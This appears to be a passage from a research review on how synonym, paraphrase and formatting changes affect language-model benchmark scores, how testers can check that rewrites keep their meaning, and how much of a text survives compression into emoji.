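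| Original option | Rewritten option |
|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs (correct) | Ladder of necessities (correct) |

Despite the instruction to preserve specialist terms, Llama made changes such as replacing "hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with "ladder of necessities". A psychology student could probably still work out the answer, but the question is now closer to a riddle than a test of terminology. The damage could be worse in subjects such as chemistry or law, where an expert may have no way to tell which standard term an invented one replaces.

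If the rewrites made about 17 percent of the MMLU questions unanswerable, that alone would explain Llama 3.3 70B's 9.3-point drop. The model scored 80.4 percent on the original questions, while guessing among four options scores 25 percent on average. Its expected score on an unanswerable question would therefore fall by about 55 points, and 9.3 is about 17 percent of 55.

Kostić and colleagues do not report that people checked the rewrites, so the true share is unknown, but 17 percent is plausible. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), people audited another set of automatic rewrites and found that only 60 to 73 percent had kept the core content. Those rewrites imitated the English of second-language speakers, though, which is a different task from replacing synonyms.

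The SQuAD results fit the same explanation, because the rewriting model had to leave the answer unchanged and the drop was much smaller. They don't prove it, since a SQuAD passage also contains the information the model needs, whereas an MMLU question depends on what the model has learned. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a model that graded students' answers, and its results also hint at this explanation. Replacing words with synonyms harmed the grading more than typing errors did, while paraphrasing whole answers had little effect. The grader sometimes rejected an altered answer because the synonym had changed its meaning or broken its grammar.

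Memorisation is another possible cause, since MMLU dates from 2021 and models may have seen its questions during training. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models scored lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals across all its benchmarks. If memorised wording were responsible, these drops should be more common on older benchmarks. The paper found a trend in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

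Kostić and colleagues have published the rewritten questions, so others could test these explanations by comparing questions whose answer options changed with those where only the question text changed. A drop concentrated in the first group would suggest that damaged terms caused it.

### A smaller effect from paraphrased questions

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found much smaller drops in score in *Brittlebench*. They had GPT-4o paraphrase questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, in three ways: by changing words, by changing grammar and with no fixed rule. For each model and benchmark, they took the largest of the three drops, then averaged these across benchmarks.

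| Model | Average of the largest drops, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 |

Kostić and colleagues also tested two of these models and found that synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 9.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 8.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is imperfect because *Brittlebench* averages over six benchmarks, but the gap is too wide for the models alone to explain, and the rewriting itself is a likely cause.

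These small losses may slightly understate the effect of paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues point out that a model's paraphrases could make questions easier by standardising their language, or that models might favour text written by other models. GPT-5 is a clear exception, but it ran with minimal reasoning, and the test does not show whether longer reasoning would have removed the effect. For most of the models, a competent paraphrase seems to lower accuracy by about a point or less. Individual answers may change more often than the drop in accuracy suggests.

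### Rankings and model size

Kostić and colleagues also examined whether the rewriting changed which models came out ahead. They used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models in two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. The 23 models form 253 pairs. After synonym substitution, τ was 0.98 on MMLU, so only two or three pairs changed order. It was 0.93 on SQuAD, where about nine pairs changed order, and 0.89 on AMEGA, where about 14 did. After syntactic changes, τ was 0.99 on MMLU and 0.87 on both SQuAD and AMEGA.

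Scores fell most on MMLU, but the models' ranking there barely changed, as one would expect if the rewriting had made some questions unanswerable for every model. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD, which Kostić and colleagues cite in concluding that rankings on the more complex tasks are fragile. But four other models had started less than one F1 point below it, so a very small change could reorder them, and the original ranking was already an unreliable way to choose between them.

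Larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of a model's size and its drop in score, but they tended to lose less on SQuAD and AMEGA (correlations of −0.47 and −0.67). Kostić and colleagues infer that greater size can make a model more fragile on some tasks.

On MMLU, however, weak models had few points to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7 percent on the original questions, almost exactly what guessing would earn, so its drop of 0.9 points is no sign of robustness. A fairer comparison divides each model's drop by the amount its original score exceeded 25 percent:

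| Model | Original MMLU accuracy | Drop in points | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

In both families, the largest model lost a smaller share than the smallest one. For the four largest Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters), the share was between 18 and 20 percent. So the MMLU results are not good evidence that larger models are more fragile. Across all 21 models that scored clearly above chance, the share was between 15 and 24 percent. A fixed set of damaged questions could again explain this narrow range, but so could a weakness that the models share.

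### Wording against presentation in agents

A change of wording might matter more when a model works through several steps, because an early difference can affect everything that follows. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested this with ten models, from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, working as agents on school mathematics, competition mathematics and questions that require facts from several documents. Each agent either reasoned step by step or alternated reasoning with actions such as looking something up. Eight extra runs compared rewriting models, bringing the total to 68 settings.

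Zhang and Guo compared two groups of changes, all meant to preserve the correct answer. The wording changes were paraphrases and synonym substitutions, both generated by the small model Qwen2.5-3B. The presentation changes reordered sentences, altered the layout or added an irrelevant sentence. The flip rate of the agents' final answers was 18.90 percentage points higher for the wording changes than for the presentation changes.

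Heavier edits of any kind might change more answers, so Zhang and Guo matched the groups for severity. They measured each edit by its Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. Within each setting, they sorted the altered questions into ten bins by distance, then trimmed the larger group in each bin to leave equal numbers of wording and presentation changes. The gap after matching was 19.69 points, and was positive in 64 of the 68 settings. Matching by shared words, embedding similarity or change in length gave gaps of 19 to 21 points.

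The matching controls for how much text changed but not for the risk of changing its meaning. An irrelevant sentence can add as many characters as a paraphrase changes, but it leaves the original question intact. A paraphrase can drop a condition from a mathematics problem, and the agent should then give a different answer. Qwen2.5-7B screened the rewrites for such errors, but Zhang and Guo leave human checks to future work. Embedding similarity does not solve the problem either, because it can stay high when a small edit reverses the meaning.

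Other results in *AgentDiff* make the size of the gap doubtful:

- In the 48 settings where the agent was not a Qwen model, the gap was 11.10 points. The average in the other 20 must therefore have been about 40.
- A second model re-examined 1,486 of the decisions that Qwen2.5-7B had made as a judge. Their agreement was only moderate (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 settings.
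- Zhang and Guo kept one model, Qwen2.5-14B, out of the main analysis as a final test, with 200 questions per setting instead of 20 to 50. They predicted a positive gap in four settings where the model was capable and the task manageable. It was positive in three, but averaged only 1.08 points.
- One table covers 28 settings from the original ten models, and in 14 of these the gap is zero or negative. The main result has only four such settings out of 68, which is hard to reconcile with that table.

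*Brittlebench* also suggests the opposite. For seven of its eight models, padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines lowered accuracy more than paraphrasing the question did. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 21.61 points with padding but did not fall with paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues did not match the changes for severity, and they measured accuracy rather than how often answers flipped. Even so, their results make it unlikely that wording matters more than presentation for models in general.

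### Does fine-tuning make models more sensitive?

After training a language model to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it by training it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning makes a model more sensitive to changes of wording. They gave 1,000 open questions to models that are now old and scored the answers with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer.

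When synonyms replaced a third of the words, Llama 7B's helpfulness score fell by 2.65 percent. The score fell by 5.38 percent for Alpaca 7B, a version of Llama fine-tuned on example answers, and by 6.71 percent for Beaver 7B, which was also trained on preferences. Wang, Ma and colleagues concluded that robustness tends to decrease with fine-tuning, and they kept that conclusion in the version of their paper published in 2025.

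The Llama 2 results do not support the claim that fine-tuning makes models less robust to synonyms. When words were replaced with synonyms, the 7B model's reward score fell by 3.39 percent before fine-tuning and 2.47 percent after. Fine-tuning did reduce that model's average robustness across all the changes, but mostly because of misspellings. Some of the synonyms were also plainly wrong. For example, "what is the meaning of veronica in english?" became "what is the meaning that veronica in english?" Percentage drops are also hard to compare between models here, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary.

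### What a certified guarantee promises

Testing can show that a model handled particular substitutions, but an untested one may still be harmful. A certified guarantee covers every substitution up to some limit. If a text has a certified radius of d, replacing up to d of its words will not change the classifier's label.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) calculated such guarantees for ChatGPT-3.5. Their method makes 1,000 copies of a text, keeping some words in each and replacing the others with synonyms. It then discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed, has the model label the rest and takes a majority vote. The guarantee applies to the result of this vote, so it doesn't cover the answer a user gets by asking the model once.

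The guarantee comes from counting how many copies an attacker could influence. Suppose that a text has n words, that each copy keeps s of them at random, and that the attacker changes d words. The share of copies that keep at least one of the attacker's words is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. In the simplest version, the other copies are unaffected. The leading label can then lose at most Δ of the vote and its rival can gain at most Δ, so the result is safe if the lead is larger than 2Δ.

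For a ten-word text with three words kept, Δ is 0.30 if the attacker changes one word and 0.533 if the attacker changes two. A label that wins by 90 percent to 10 percent has a lead of 0.80. This is more than twice Δ for one change (0.60) but less than twice Δ for two (1.07), so the label is safe against any one-word change but has no guarantee against two.

In *CluCERT*, the required lead is 2γΔ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and represents how well the synonyms preserve the meaning. A smaller γ gives a larger certified radius. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so an attacker's word could still influence the copy after it is replaced. The simple counting argument assumes no such influence, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the method's treatment of it. The guarantee is also statistical, with 95 percent confidence, because the method samples the possible copies instead of trying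 them all.

The average certified radius was 1.58 words for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. The method first removes the words that the model rates as least important, so these figures count changes to the shortened text.

A larger radius is not always better, because the definition covers any replacement, not just synonyms. With a radius of 1, a model must give "The film was good" and "The film was bad" the same label. In a mathematics problem, it would have to give the same answer when "three apples" is changed to "five apples".

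## How can one check that a rewrite kept the meaning?

Before treating a changed answer as a model's error, a tester must check that the rewrite kept the meaning. Researchers who checked often found that at least half of the rewrites were faulty.

### How near-synonyms fail

A thesaurus lists words that can replace each other in some sentences, but they may not fit the particular sentence a tester is rewriting. The table gives an example of each common fault. The word-sense example comes from Chiang and Lee's *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), and the examples for grammar and register (the level of formality or period style) come from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020).

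| Source of the fault | Original | Rewrite | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several senses | I highly recommend it | I highly urge it | "Urge" matches "recommend" only in the sense of pressing for something |
| Fixed expression | The mayor cut red tape | The mayor cut crimson tape | The reference to bureaucracy disappears |
| Technical term | A significant difference (p = 0.03) | A major difference (p = 0.03) | A statistically significant difference can be tiny |
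| Grammar | A grating, emaciated flick | A grates, lanky flick | "Grates" cannot follow "a" here |
| Register | Shall I compare thee to a summer's day? | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | Modern slang clashes with "thee" |
| Implication | She managed to open the door | She opened the door | The hint that it was difficult disappears |

Simple programs often choose synonyms with the wrong sense because they pool the synonyms of all of a word's senses. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions that one such program made in news texts using WordNet. They found that 20.2 percent suited the sense of the original word, while 75.4 percent belonged to a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. These shares are approximate because software identified the sense of each original word and can make mistakes. WordNet also divides senses finely, so a synonym from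 a neighbouring sense is sometimes harmless.

Grammar causes more trouble in languages whose words take many endings. In *Precision vs. Perturbation*, Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025) adapted two English substitution programs, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, to Ukrainian. Dictionaries list words in their basic form, so Mudryi and Ignatenko had to inflect every dictionary synonym to match the word it replaced. The inflection software occasionally produced ungrammatical forms.

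### Same truth conditions, same impression, same answer

The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true. "She managed to open the door" and "She opened the door" have the same truth conditions, but a reader of the first also learns that the door was hard to open. Readers also pick up tone, emphasis and clues about the writer, and almost any change of wording alters some of these, so a tester who required everything to stay the same would reject nearly every rewrite.

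Most tests have the narrower requirement that the correct answer to the test question stay the same. A rewrite that keeps the truth conditions usually meets this requirement, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a task in which a model must say whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" in the passage preserves its meaning but changes the correct answer.

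The reverse can also happen. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, tested models that label medical articles by the kind of study they report. They made two kinds of change, using a large database of medical terms:

- Synonym substitution keeps the concept, as when "colorectal cancer" becomes "large intestine cancer".
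- Concept substitution replaces it with another of the same type, as when "colorectal cancer" becomes "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV".

The second change alters the sentence's meaning by naming a different disease. But an article that reports a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with people who do not, still reports one after the change, so its label should stay the same. Ming and colleagues found larger drops under concept substitution than under synonym substitution for every model they tested. The larger drops are better evidence that the models used the disease as a clue to the type of study than that they failed to recognise equivalent words. Calling both changes "synonyms" would have made the drops look like such a failure.

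The harshest test replaced every medical term of the chosen types with a different concept and also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random. The baseline model, a classifier built on the language model SPECTER2, got 25.4 percent of its previously correct labels wrong. This result is harder to interpret, because a random deletion could remove a word such as "randomized" that the correct label depends on.

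### What people found when they checked

In 2020 Morris and colleagues studied film and business reviews altered by TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that search for synonyms that mislead a classifier. The classifiers were BERT and an older type of network. Ten people compared each rewrite in a sample with its original and rated from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the rewrite than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's rewrites and 32 percent of GeneticAttack's.

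Some of the rewrites obviously changed the meaning. One review praised a film's makers for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler turned into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and BERT changed its label from negative to positive, which is arguably correct for the new wording.

Earlier checks gave a better impression partly because raters judged whether two sentences were "similar". Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. A tester should therefore ask directly whether the rewrite kept the meaning.

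They then made TextFooler stricter by requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the embeddings of the old and new words, and at least 0.98 between the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts. They had chosen these thresholds from people's ratings. The new version also rejected any substitution that introduced an error detected by the grammar checker LanguageTool. The average rating for rewritten short film reviews rose from 3.37 to 4.18, while the share of attacks that fooled BERT fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent. The attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets.

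Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. The fall in successful attacks probably overstates how many earlier successes were invalid, because such strict thresholds also discard good synonyms and leave the program fewer words to try. Some real failures remained, though. For example, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but replacing "film" with "films" changed the label to positive.

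Wang, Xu and colleagues built the AdvGLUE benchmark by filtering a much larger collection of rewrites (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021). They started with rewrites that had fooled one model, and kept those that also fooled two others and changed no more than 15 percent of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining rewrite without seeing the intended label. A rewrite stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them gave it the same label as the original.

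The table gives averages for five programs that change individual words. The last column is calculated from the published shares and covers only the rewrites that people saw.

| Task | Removed automatically | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected, as a share of those people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (SST-2) | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
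| The same, with fewer labels (RTE) | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 84.7% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

Wang and colleagues state that around 90 percent of the examples changed the meaning or misled people. The table does not support that figure, because people never saw most of the removed examples, and failing to fool a second model does not show whether a rewrite kept the meaning. Among the rewrites that people saw, closer to 50 to 70 percent were faulty.

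Even this range is somewhat too high, because people also disagree about unaltered texts. In a trial on original MNLI items, an individual annotator gave the official label 80.4 percent of the time. If annotators made mistakes independently, the chance that at least four out of five would give that label is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) = 0.75, for p = 0.804

so about a quarter of the originals would have failed the same check. For film reviews, where p was 0.892, about 9 percent would have failed. The rejection rates of 71 and 53 percent are far above these levels, so the rewriting evidently did most of the damage.

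Synonyms harmed meaning more than misspellings did. Depending on the task, people rejected 57 to 78 percent of the rewrites from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, but only 22 to 54 percent of those from TextBugger, which introduces typing errors. Readers can usually recognize a misspelled word, but they can't tell from a wrong synonym which word it replaced.

Models also make errors on rewrites that people judged to have kept the meaning. On the TextFooler examples that passed the human check, the large version of BERT averaged 42.0 percent accuracy, compared with its usual score of about 86. DeBERTa, a stronger model of the time, averaged 65.1 percent, compared with about 93. These examples had already fooled several models, so the results describe wordings that are unusually likely to cause errors.

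### The same faults in newer tests

Mudryi and Ignatenko reviewed 900 of their Ukrainian rewrites by hand, accepting a replacement if it kept the original word's meaning and grammatical form. Depending on the dataset, they accepted 23 to 40 percent of single-word replacements, 38 to 51 percent of TextFooler's and 36 to 42 percent of BERT-Attack's. In one headline, Formula 1 "teams" became "commands", because the Ukrainian word for a team can also mean an order.

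Mudryi and Ignatenko also gave GPT-4o rewrites that had fooled smaller models. Its accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 15 percentage points across six combinations of program and dataset. They describe this as vulnerability to changes that preserve meaning, but their own review found that most of the replacements changed the meaning. Faulty rewrites don't necessarily explain the whole drop, though, because a rewrite can change the meaning without changing the correct label. For example, BERT-Attack changed "very nice cookie! fresh, aromatic" to the same praise for milk, which should not alter the rating. To separate the model's mistakes from the effect of faulty rewrites, someone would have to check whether each rewrite changed the correct label.

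*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, a 2026 study of automatic grading in which synonyms reduced reliability the most, has a similar problem. The paper examines two answers that the grader, Qwen 2.5 72B, accepted in the original but rejected after synonym substitution. In the first, the software changed a student's "the motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off", so the grader was right to reject it.

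In the second answer, the student explained that topaz was the hardest of several minerals. After substitution, the answer contained garbled phrases such as "none others them same materials", so a person might have rejected it too. But the grader rejected it for naming quartz, a word that appears nowhere in the answer. Two cases are too few to show how much of the overall drop came from faulty rewrites and how much from the grader's misreading.

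### Automatic safeguards

A tester can protect names, numbers and technical terms from being changed in the rewrite. Instructing the model to keep them is not enough, since the model that rewrote the Maslow question had received such an instruction. It is more reliable to replace each term with a placeholder before the rewriting and restore it afterwards. Someone must still list every term that matters, and the words around a protected term can change its role. For example, "at least 18 patients" and "up to 18 patients" contain the same number and noun but differ in meaning.

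Context-aware programs use a language model to find words that fit a gap. The results are usually fluent, but a word can fit a sentence without meaning the same as the one it replaces. In the Ukrainian review, the adjectives still agreed after the swap because "cookie" and "milk" are both neuter nouns. Chiang and Lee hid words in news texts and took BERT's 30 best suggestions for each. On average, those 30 included only 0.08 WordNet synonyms of the hidden word in the right sense. WordNet omits many acceptable substitutes, so the number of acceptable suggestions is probably higher. A newer model given the whole sentence and an instruction to preserve its meaning should do better than one filling a gap.

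Similarity filters remove some bad candidates, but they work poorly on the hardest cases. Chiang and Lee tested how well the similarity of word embeddings separated synonyms that match a word's sense in context from synonyms that match a different sense. It scored 0.627 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The embeddings separated synonyms from opposites almost perfectly (0.980), because their makers had adjusted them for that purpose. But when the filter compared sentences instead of words, replacing words with opposites lowered similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

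A very high threshold can turn a synonym test into a test of word endings, because other forms of the same word, such as "films" for "film", tend to score higher than true synonyms.

A two-way entailment check is better suited to catching a reversed or missing claim. It is meant to test whether the original and the rewrite are true under the same conditions, so a rewrite can pass even if it has the wrong register or loses an implication. It would also reject every concept substitution in the medical study, even those that left the correct label unchanged. The check is also unreliable for specialised terms that the entailment model has not learned.

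### Blind judges

People can check directly whether a rewrite still supports the right answer. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska describe the ideal judge as an oracle that always answers correctly and rejects any text that no longer suits the task. In practice, a group of readers can stand in for the oracle:

1. Mix originals and rewrites, and show each reader only one version of an item.
2. Ask the question that the model will face, and allow the answer "the text does not say".
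3. Keep a rewrite if its readers give the original's correct answer about as often as readers of the original do.

Jin and colleagues used an early form of this check for TextFooler in 2019. They shuffled original and altered texts and had two native speakers label them. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also compares people's accuracy on both kinds of text. Including the originals shows how many disagreements would occur without any rewriting. Showing each reader only one version matters because someone who has just read "riveting ride" may be more forgiving of the rewrite "baffling motorbike".

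This check covers only the question asked. Readers would pass the rewritten milk review if asked whether the customer was pleased, but the rewrite would be useless for testing whether a model can recover what the customer bought. Readers also need enough expertise to notice when a rewrite has distorted a technical term, and experts are expensive to hire.

### When a model approves its own rewrites

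Checking thousands of rewrites by hand is slow, so testers often use a language model instead. If the same model wrote the rewrites, its approval is weak evidence that they kept the meaning. A model that replaces "significant" with "major" in a statistical report may well miss the error when it checks the result.

Suppose that 20 of 100 rewrites are faulty and that checkers never reject a good one. An independent checker that catches 14 of the faulty rewrites approves 86, of which 6 (7 percent) are faulty. A checker that tends to miss the same errors as the writer might catch only 4 and approve 96, of which 16 (17 percent) are faulty. The worse checker has the higher approval rate, so a high approval rate alone is not evidence that the rewrites are good.

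Checking rewrites with a different model from the one that wrote them helps only if the two models make different mistakes. In *AgentDiff*, a small Qwen2.5 model wrote the paraphrases and a larger one screened them, so both may have made the same mistakes. If the tested model is the checker, it will tend to discard the rewrites that it interprets differently from the originals. Those rewrites are the most likely to change its answers, so discarding them makes the model seem more robust than it is.

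The problem is older than language-model checkers. Morris and colleagues reported that their stricter program introduced no grammatical errors, but they had used LanguageTool both to filter the rewrites and to count the errors. Chiang and Lee later added an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms to each of 1,039 correct news texts, and LanguageTool found an average of only 0.97 errors per text. Filtering with LanguageTool had favoured rewrites with errors that LanguageTool misses, and the stricter program's rewrites often contained wrong verb forms.

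Chiang and Lee recommend testing the checkers. A tester can mix in rewrites that deliberately change the meaning, such as by reversing a claim or using a wrong technical term, and count how many the checker catches. People should also examine a random sample of the rewrites it approved. If they find no faults in 100, the true share of faulty rewrites could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A 3 percent fault rate would be enough to explain the drop of about one point that *Brittlebench* found for most models after paraphrasing. To rule out a rate above 1 percent, people would need to find no faults in about 300 approved rewrites.

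## How much of a text survives compression into emoji?

Unlike replacing words with good synonyms, compressing a text into emoji almost always loses some of its meaning, because there are far fewer emoji than words. Published tests suggest that emoji preserve a text's subject and mood better than its names, conditions and exact relations. This evidence is limited because the largest test used short sentences that a model had written to suit emoji, and the other tests on whole texts used five prompts and one poem.

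### The round trip

In an emoji round trip, the encoder turns a text into emoji and the decoder rebuilds the text from the emoji alone. Either can be a person or a model. A careful test has five steps:

1. Choose sources that the decoder is unlikely to know, and list the facts in each one before encoding it.
2. Give the encoder the source, a length limit and an instruction to use only emoji.
3. Remove everything except emoji from its output.
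4. Give the emoji to the decoder in a new session, without a title, notes or earlier conversation.
5. Score the rebuilt text against the list of facts, and use unrelated texts to find the floor.

A low score could mean that the encoder left a fact out or that the decoder misread the emoji. Giving the same emoji to several decoders helps show which happened. If none of them recovers the fact, the encoder probably left it out.

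Long before language models could translate text into emoji, people did it by hand. For *Emoji Dick*, a 2010 project by Fred Benenson, paid online workers translated Herman Melville's novel *Moby-Dick* sentence by sentence, and other workers voted for the best versions. Radford, Chisholm and colleagues (2016) analysed 9,971 of the resulting pairs, which averaged 20.8 words and 9.4 emoji. The text had 16,454 different words and the translation had 470 different emoji, or one for every 35 different words. A program that matched emoji to the words they most often accompanied linked a single emoji to "man", "men" and "Ahab", the captain's name. A decoder could not tell from that emoji alone whether the sentence was about Ahab or another man.

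### What emoji carry poorly

Take these two sentences:

> Maria phoned the police after someone smashed her window.

> Ms Chen will get a phone call from the police about the three windows she smashed.

Both mention a woman, a phone call, the police and broken glass, in that order. An encoder that draws what it can might write the same sequence for each:

> 👩 📞 👮 🪟 💥

More symbols could separate the two sentences, but each addition brings a new ambiguity:

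| Detail | First sentence | Second sentence | Possible addition | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Maria | Ms Chen | Letter symbols such as 🇲 | They spell the name instead of picturing it |
| Tense | Past | Future | 🔜 | It could apply to the call or the damage |
| Quantity | One window | Three windows | 🪟🪟🪟 | Repetition can also mean emphasis |
| Who phoned whom | Maria phoned the police | The police will phone Ms Chen | ➡️ | An arrow can also mean "and then" |
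| Who broke the glass | Someone else | Ms Chen | A second 👩 before 💥 | It could be a different woman |

Repetition is a problem in *Emoji Dick*. Radford and colleagues found that the same emoji appeared twice in a row 3.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for words. They could not tell whether the repeats meant "very" or "many".

Negation is at least as difficult. Adding ❌ to the sequence could mean that the woman did not phone, that the police did not come or that nobody smashed the window. In English, the position of "not" usually shows which part of the sentence is negated, but emoji have no agreed grammar for this.

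Given these five emoji, a decoder will probably choose the more familiar story, in which a victim calls the police. It will score well if most of the test texts are familiar stories. A tester can include pairs like this one and count a success only if the decoder gets both texts right. The encoder then has to encode the two texts differently.

### Few symbols can mean many tokens

Models process text as tokens, so emoji that look compact on a screen may not shorten the input. Computers store many emoji as several characters joined together. The dark-skinned woman firefighter 👩🏿‍🚒, for example, combines a woman, a skin-tone modifier, an invisible joining character and a fire engine. These take up 15 bytes, while the word "firefighter" takes up 11. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, often split rarer emoji into several pieces.

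*How Long Is a Piece of String?*, a 2026 comparison of ten tokenizers, measures efficiency as the number of characters divided by the number of tokens. By this measure, the word "window" scores 6 if it is one token, while an emoji stored as one character scores 0.33 if it takes three. Token counts vary between models. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B uses three tokens for each skin-tone modifier alone, while Mistral 7B uses five for the darkest tone and fewer for the others.

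The sentence about Maria is roughly ten tokens long. Its five-emoji version saves nothing if each emoji takes two tokens, and is about 50 percent longer if each takes three.

The number of emoji in a text depends on how they are counted. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found that counting each stored character, instead of each symbol a reader sees, raised the average emoji count in models' answers by 15.0 percent. The increase was 5.4 percent for Claude 3 Haiku and 31.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the counting method could change which model seemed to write the longest answers. A limit such as "at most ten emoji" should therefore include a definition of a single emoji.

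### Emoji as hints for missing words

In *Emojinize*, Klein, Aydin and West (2024) tested how much emoji help people guess a hidden word. They took 1,000 short passages from news articles and free e-books and masked one noun, verb, adjective or adverb in each. Some readers saw only the passage with its gap, while others also saw emoji for the missing word, chosen by a person or by OpenAI's GPT-4. Klein and colleagues then repeated the test with a language model as the reader.

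| Hint | Correct guesses by people | Correct guesses by a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 46.5% |
| Emoji chosen by people | 35.9% | 53.4% |
| Emoji chosen by GPT-4 | 43.1% | 61.9% |

Without emoji, people missed 72.2 percent of the words. GPT-4's emoji raised their success rate by 15.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 55 percent, and emoji chosen by people raised it by 8.1 points, a relative gain of 29 percent. GPT-4's emoji therefore eliminated about a fifth of those misses. The model did better without emoji than people did with the best emoji, which shows how much a decoder can guess from the surrounding text.

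The comparison may underrate how well people can encode text into emoji. They had to find each emoji in a grid of the whole set, without keyword search, and they used an average of 1.49 emoji per word, compared with 1.78 for GPT-4. Both were also limited by the emoji available. Klein and colleagues note that there is an emoji for "dog" but none for "spaniel".

In another experiment, the system generated several emoji translations for each word, had a model guess the word from each, and kept the translation that worked best. The model's success rate rose from 61.9 to 73.4 percent, but people's was 42.6 percent, slightly below their original result. The selection had evidently found emoji that were easier for the model to decode, but not for people. A high round-trip score can likewise depend on tendencies the encoder and decoder share, especially if they come from the same developer.

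*Emojinize* only partly tests whether text can be recovered from emoji, because most of the passage stayed in words. When the missing text was a phrase of several words, emoji raised the rate of correct guesses from 9.0 to just 13.8 percent.

### A corpus of sentences and emoji

In *EmojiLM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write whole sentences on topics such as food, weather and sports, together with an emoji version of each. This gave them about 504,000 pairs, with an average text length of 15.18 and an average of 7.97 emoji. They trained smaller models on most of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

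The best emoji-to-text model scored 25.8 out of 100 for single-word overlap with the source text, and 10.6 when runs of up to four words also counted. Paraphrasing lowers these scores even when the meaning is preserved, so they do not show how much meaning the model recovered. Peng and colleagues also showed people an emoji sequence with two English translations, one from the corpus and one from their model, and asked which was better. People chose the corpus version 45 percent of the time. But they were judging which text suited the emoji, and a sentence can do that well while differing from the source. For example, "A man is walking his dog" fits 👨🐕 at least as well as "My uncle is afraid of dogs".

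The sentences were also unusually easy to express in emoji. GPT-3.5 wrote them for that purpose, on topics that Peng and colleagues took from emoji categories. A legal notice or a set of instructions would probably lose more.

### One emoji, several meanings

A decoder must also choose among the meanings of each emoji. Huang, Yu and Yi (2026) tested this in *EMODIS* with 1,000 sentences, each containing an ambiguous emoji and paired with two alternative contexts. In one example, someone posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. In one context the emoji is a reaction to shocking news, and in the other it refers to a weapon.

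A model that always chose the most common meaning could get about half the answers right. Huang and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model was right in both contexts:

| Reader | Correct answers | Correct in both contexts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4 | 75.2% | 58.8% |
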